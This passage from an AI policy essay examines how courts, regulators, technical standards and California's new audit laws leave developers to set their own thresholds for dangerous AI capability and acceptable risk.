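The seven-month interval is a rough measure. It is the time between two OpenAI decisions, and the company had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being certain that the model had reached that level. The underlying ability probably grew more gradually. We also can't predict from a single interval how long the next step will take.

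Slow courts matter less if the words they interpret stay in force. The restriction on solely automated decisions dates from a 1995 directive, and the Court's reading of it 28 years later was still useful because new credit-scoring systems raised the same question as old ones. A ruling on "foreseeable and material" could also stay useful for a long time, and courts in New York and Illinois could consult it because their states copied California's definition.

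Companies, by contrast, can change their frameworks at any time. OpenAI published a second framework three months after the February complaint and was revising the first by August. If a court ever decides whether OpenAI read "in conjunction with" fairly, the passage may no longer exist by then. OpenAI could even concede the point and still write its preferred reading into the next version.

Regulators can keep up with new models more easily than courts can. The Commission published its guidance less than a year after the AI Act entered into force, and California's emergency office gave its view of the Hugging Face breach within four weeks of the public learning about it. But neither has both the power to make binding interpretations and the practice of explaining them case by case. New York's financial regulator will come closer to having both once the RAISE Act takes effect. If it publishes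 its answers, it could answer a question like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex before the next model replaces that one.

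## Do technical standards fix the threshold or only the procedure?

Judges and regulators would have less to interpret if engineers had already defined a term in a technical standard. A standard can do this by setting a threshold for how much of something is too much, or it can set only a procedure for testing, documenting and reviewing. Nearly all the standards and codes that bear on dangerous AI set procedures and leave the threshold to the developer.

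Some medical equipment standards fix a threshold, and others fix only a procedure. The electrical safety standard IEC 60601-1 allows no more than 10 microamps to leak, in normal use, through a part designed for direct contact with a patient's heart. ISO 14971, the standard on managing the risks of medical devices, sets out how manufacturers should look for hazards and estimate risks, but it has no comparable limit and lets them decide which risks are acceptable. An inspector can measure whether a heart monitor leaks too much current, but checking a manufacturer against ISO 14971 mostly means reading its files.

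Aviation has both a threshold and a procedure. Regulators set the one-in-a-billion figure, and the engineering body SAE International published methods for showing that a design meets it. AI has many procedures but very few thresholds.

### Who chooses the level in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable general-purpose models. The Code's chairs, independent experts appointed by the Commission, describe it on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The Code's central requirement is that developers "define appropriate systemic risk tiers", where "systemic risk" is the Act's term for a large-scale risk from such models. The tiers must be "measurable" and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet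 reached.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at hacking. All the percentages in this example are invented.

1. The company identifies the risk and writes scenarios, such as a criminal using the model to break into a hospital. It can't leave hacking out, because the Code names it as a risk that every signatory has to assess.
2. It defines its tiers. Tier 2 might begin when a model completes 50 percent of a set of simulated break-ins.
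3. It tests the model, which completes 44 percent, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
4. It adds a safety margin, which must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". With a margin of 10 percentage points, the company treats the result as 54 percent and the model is in Tier 2. With a margin of 5 points, the model stays below it.
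5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.
6. It sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The company chooses the level in steps 2, 4 and 5. A competitor could start its own Tier 2 at 80 percent, and that tier would be just as measurable.

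CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that developers determine how much risk is acceptable, but argues that they can't adjust their tolerance ahead of a release because they have to define the tiers in advance. This constraint is real but probably weaker than it sounds, because the Code lets a company update its framework if it records how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. The leading companies have revised their thresholds many times in three years, so a company may change an inconvenient tier within months, though it would now have to defend the change to a regulator.

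The Code has many exact numbers, but they govern the procedure rather than the threshold. A developer has to submit at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It normally can't delay an outside evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days, and it has to review its framework at least every 12 months. A regulator could easily prove that a developer had sent only four samples, but would have much more trouble proving that a tier was not "appropriate".

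The one exception is a level that changes over time. Under the Code, a developer does not have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than a model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. That level rises whenever a more capable open model is released, whether or not the models below it are dangerous.

The Code could still lead to a common level. Signatories accept that the AI Office's guidance governs how the Code is interpreted, so the Office could announce that it will not accept a Tier 2 set above a certain score on a certain test. Now that the Commission has enforcement powers, the Office can also reject a company's justification. Either step would bring "appropriate" closer to a rule, but the Office would need enough confidence in the test to defend the number in court.

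### The same pattern elsewhere

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and to assess and treat its risks against those criteria. A company can therefore be certified for following the required process while accepting more risk than another certified company.

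The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, "does not prescribe risk tolerance". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published reports in 2025 on how to assess dangerous capabilities and set thresholds. The reports compare methods and leave each company to choose its own thresholds.

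The clearest wording on this question is in *AI Risk Management* (May 2026), a draft by CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that the Commission asked to write technical standards for the AI Act. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The quoted wording comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, the medical device standard.

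| Instrument | What it requires or declines to do | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" | Developer, subject to the AI Office's review |
| Draft EU risk-management standard | "does not specify acceptable risk levels" | Provider of the AI system |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Set criteria for acceptable and unacceptable risks | Organisation seeking the certificate |
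| NIST framework | "does not prescribe risk tolerance" | Whoever uses the framework |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Compare ways of testing and setting thresholds | Each company |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework that explains how the developer assesses its thresholds | Developer |

The drafters had good reasons for this. The European risk-management draft has to cover hiring software, exam grading and medical devices, and no single number could express an acceptable risk to health, safety and fundamental rights for all of them. That reason is weaker for the Code, which deals only with frontier models, but its drafters found danger as hard to measure as the companies did.

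Procedural standards can still remove many borderline cases. With an agreed rule for scoring cheating, for example, two regulators would at least use the same time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. They could still disagree if one considered a 40-hour horizon too dangerous and the other accepted 200 hours.

A standard that sets only a procedure can also lead to a threshold as developers adopt similar practices. The European risk-management draft requires providers to take the "state of the art", which it describes as generally accepted good practice, into account when they judge whether a system is fit to sell. If most developers came to use similar limits, a company with a much looser one would have to justify it, even though no standard contained the number. This is the kind of settled practice that optimists expect, but because it would come from the industry itself, it would be no stricter than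 most of the industry was willing to accept.

### How technical text gets legal force

Companies can usually ignore a technical standard, but harmonised standards are harder to ignore because the European Union gives companies that follow them a legal advantage.

1. The Commission consults interested groups and sends CEN and CENELEC a request. According to the training slides CEN and CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), the request contains an exhaustive list of standards and describes what they need to cover. The two bodies can merge or split items but have little other freedom to change the list.
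2. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft. National standards bodies then have 12 weeks to vote and comment, as Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains for the first of these drafts.
3. The standards bodies finish the text, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Once the citation appears, regulators must presume that a high-risk AI system that conforms to the standard also meets the AI Act's requirements, though only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", in the words of the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*.

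A company that sells hiring software could argue from scratch that its risk management satisfies the Act, or it could follow the standard and be presumed to comply unless the regulator shows otherwise. This is called the presumption of conformity. Most companies would prefer to follow the standard, so the engineers on the committee that writes it can interpret much of the law before any judge sees a case.

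The AI Act requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system be acceptable. If a standard contains only a procedure for setting the risk criterion, and a provider follows it but sets a lenient criterion, it is unclear whether regulators have to presume that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The same question came up with medical devices. In 2012 the European edition of ISO 14971 gained new annexes that listed points on which the standard fell short of EU law. One was that the standard let manufacturers decide which risks were acceptable. EU law at the time required them to reduce all risks as far as possible, so a company could follow the standard fully and still break the law. The Commission could insist on a similar warning for AI. That would stop companies from using compliance with the standard as a legal defence, but it would not set a limit on acceptable risk.

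### Human oversight, late

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. DIN, the German standards body, published the corresponding draft standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in English in August. Its contents list distinguishes three kinds of oversight measure: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Other clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, testing for automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily), and cases where nobody can intervene in real time.

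These headings cover much of what diplomats argued about in talks on autonomous weapons, including how long a person has to react. A standards committee could make better progress because it cannot bind armies and because hiring and lending decisions leave time for review. A clause on reaction time could require a provider to work out and document how many seconds a reviewer needs. That would expose reviewers who approve decisions unread, but it would not settle whether 20 seconds per decision is enough unless the committee included a minimum in the standard.

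Legislators set one threshold themselves. At least two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The number is easy to check and somewhat arbitrary, like the other numbers that have made legal terms precise. The draft standard adds procedural clauses on the reviewers' competence and their independence from each other.

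The standards are very late. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to publish delayed standards without the usual formal vote if national members approved them in the enquiry, leaving any comments for the next edition. They called this an "exceptional and temporary measure". Human oversight was still part of a broader draft that December, when Spain's AI agency issued its own advice, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025). It had become a separate project by March 2026, according to the Serbian standards body ISS (2026). DIN records that the German enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October.

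The duties that the standard was meant to explain were due to apply on 2 August 2026, five days before DIN published the draft. Legislators postponed them in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. When the Commission proposed the amendments in late 2025, trade unions did not expect them to affect the committee's work much (ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025)).

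The postponement shows that relying on technical standards for precision can delay the law. The legal term was ready in 2024, but the requirements were put off because the standards were not finished. Optimists can call this sensible, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what "effectively" means. The AI Act's duties on frontier models were not delayed, because the Code of Practice took the place of a standard. But the Code has less legal force than a standard, and it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

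### What auditors could settle

Outside auditors can make a vague term more precise by applying it to many companies in the same way. US companies' accounts must be free of "material" misstatements, but no statute sets a figure for what counts as material. Auditors came to use 5 percent of profit as a rule of thumb. In 1999 the Securities and Exchange Commission accepted this as a starting point but warned against relying on it alone. SB 53 also uses "material", so if a few firms audited every frontier developer, they might develop a similar convention.

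California's SB 1047 would have required independent audits, but legislators left them out of SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts who advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without robust verification the state would probably enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. In February 2026 Scott Wiener predicted that audit provisions could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

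They returned sooner, in a weaker form. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditing.

- AB 1405 creates a state registry. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work, and that each report must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards.
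- SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. An applicant has to show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose the metrics and methods it will use. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not oblige any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Illinois plans to begin audits of frontier developers in 2028 under its own law, SB 315.

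Audits of this kind could have helped with the complaint that OpenAI's safety reports lacked the risk tiers it had promised. An auditor would have had to report whether OpenAI followed its framework, and so decide whether the May document contained promises. If the same auditor later examined Anthropic and Google, it would find it hard to justify interpreting their frameworks by a different rule.

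Such an audit would not set the threshold. Suppose that under one developer's framework, a model is too dangerous if it doubles novices' success rate, while under a competitor's, it is too dangerous only if it triples that rate. Both companies release models that multiply the success rate by 2.4, without safeguards. The auditor should find that the first company broke its framework and that the competitor complied, although the models are equally dangerous.

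An earlier version of SB 813 might have gone further. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have created a state commission on AI standards and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard". Neither is in the final law, which requires a state agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups will advise on standards and criteria, and the agency must revise its criteria as technology and good practice change. A common reading could plausibly develop there, but the law doesn't oblige a developer to adopt it.

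How much an auditor can check also depends on how detailed a company's framework is. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the level of detail as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report argues that acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed. It recommends letting companies design their own risk management while requiring them to disclose evidence that the government can verify. This implies that a framework needs enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company has followed it. An auditor could use a named test with a stated score, but not a statement such as "We test for biological risks." The state could ask for that detail now without choosing the score itself.

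*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, argues that the proposed audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on prerequisites that the proposal does not state. Without an accepted test to apply, an auditor can confirm that a company ran its own test, but not that the test was any good.

### Who pays the auditor

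Developers will choose and pay their auditors, so critics can fairly expect the auditors to prefer lenient readings. An auditor who reads "material" strictly may lose the next contract to one who doesn't. If the lenient reading then becomes accepted practice, the term will be more precise, but its threshold will be too lenient.

There is good evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report. In a 2013 study, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings.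 These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

California adopted only some of these protections. Under SB 813, a verification organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state can suspend or remove an organisation over a conflict of interest. But the developer still picks the auditor, and neither law adopts random assignment or a central fund.

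The choice of organisation matters because SB 813 lets each one propose its own metrics. Suppose five organisations consider a model's help excessive if it multiplies novices' success by at least 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 respectively. A model that multiplies it by 2.6 would fail with three of them, but a developer that can choose will go to one of the other two. Random assignment would prevent that, but the result would then depend on luck, with a 60 percent chance of failing.

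Supporters reply that letting the industry assess itself would be worse. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the public can't let the industry "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Verification organisations will have to send the state yearly summaries of their methods, so officials could notice if one passes models that the others would fail. A developer that buys a lenient audit also gets less protection from it, since a court can give the audit little weight.

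This reply works better for reports of fact than for choices of threshold. Gujarat had a legal limit on smoke, so a second measurement could expose a false report. A recheck could also catch an auditor who falsely claims that a company ran a test. But an auditor who decides that a tripling is acceptable has not reported anything false, so a recheck can't catch that decision unless someone else has already set the threshold.

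Few people are also both expert and independent. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives incident reports, while one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and AB 1405 bars auditors from assigning staff who had major responsibility for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. But with so few specialists, auditors and developers may come to agree on what is normal even if nobody's fee depends on it.

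On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors without human input. The proposed baseline standards could turn out to be another list of tests and reports, but a cap would require officials to set a threshold for how much of that use is allowed.
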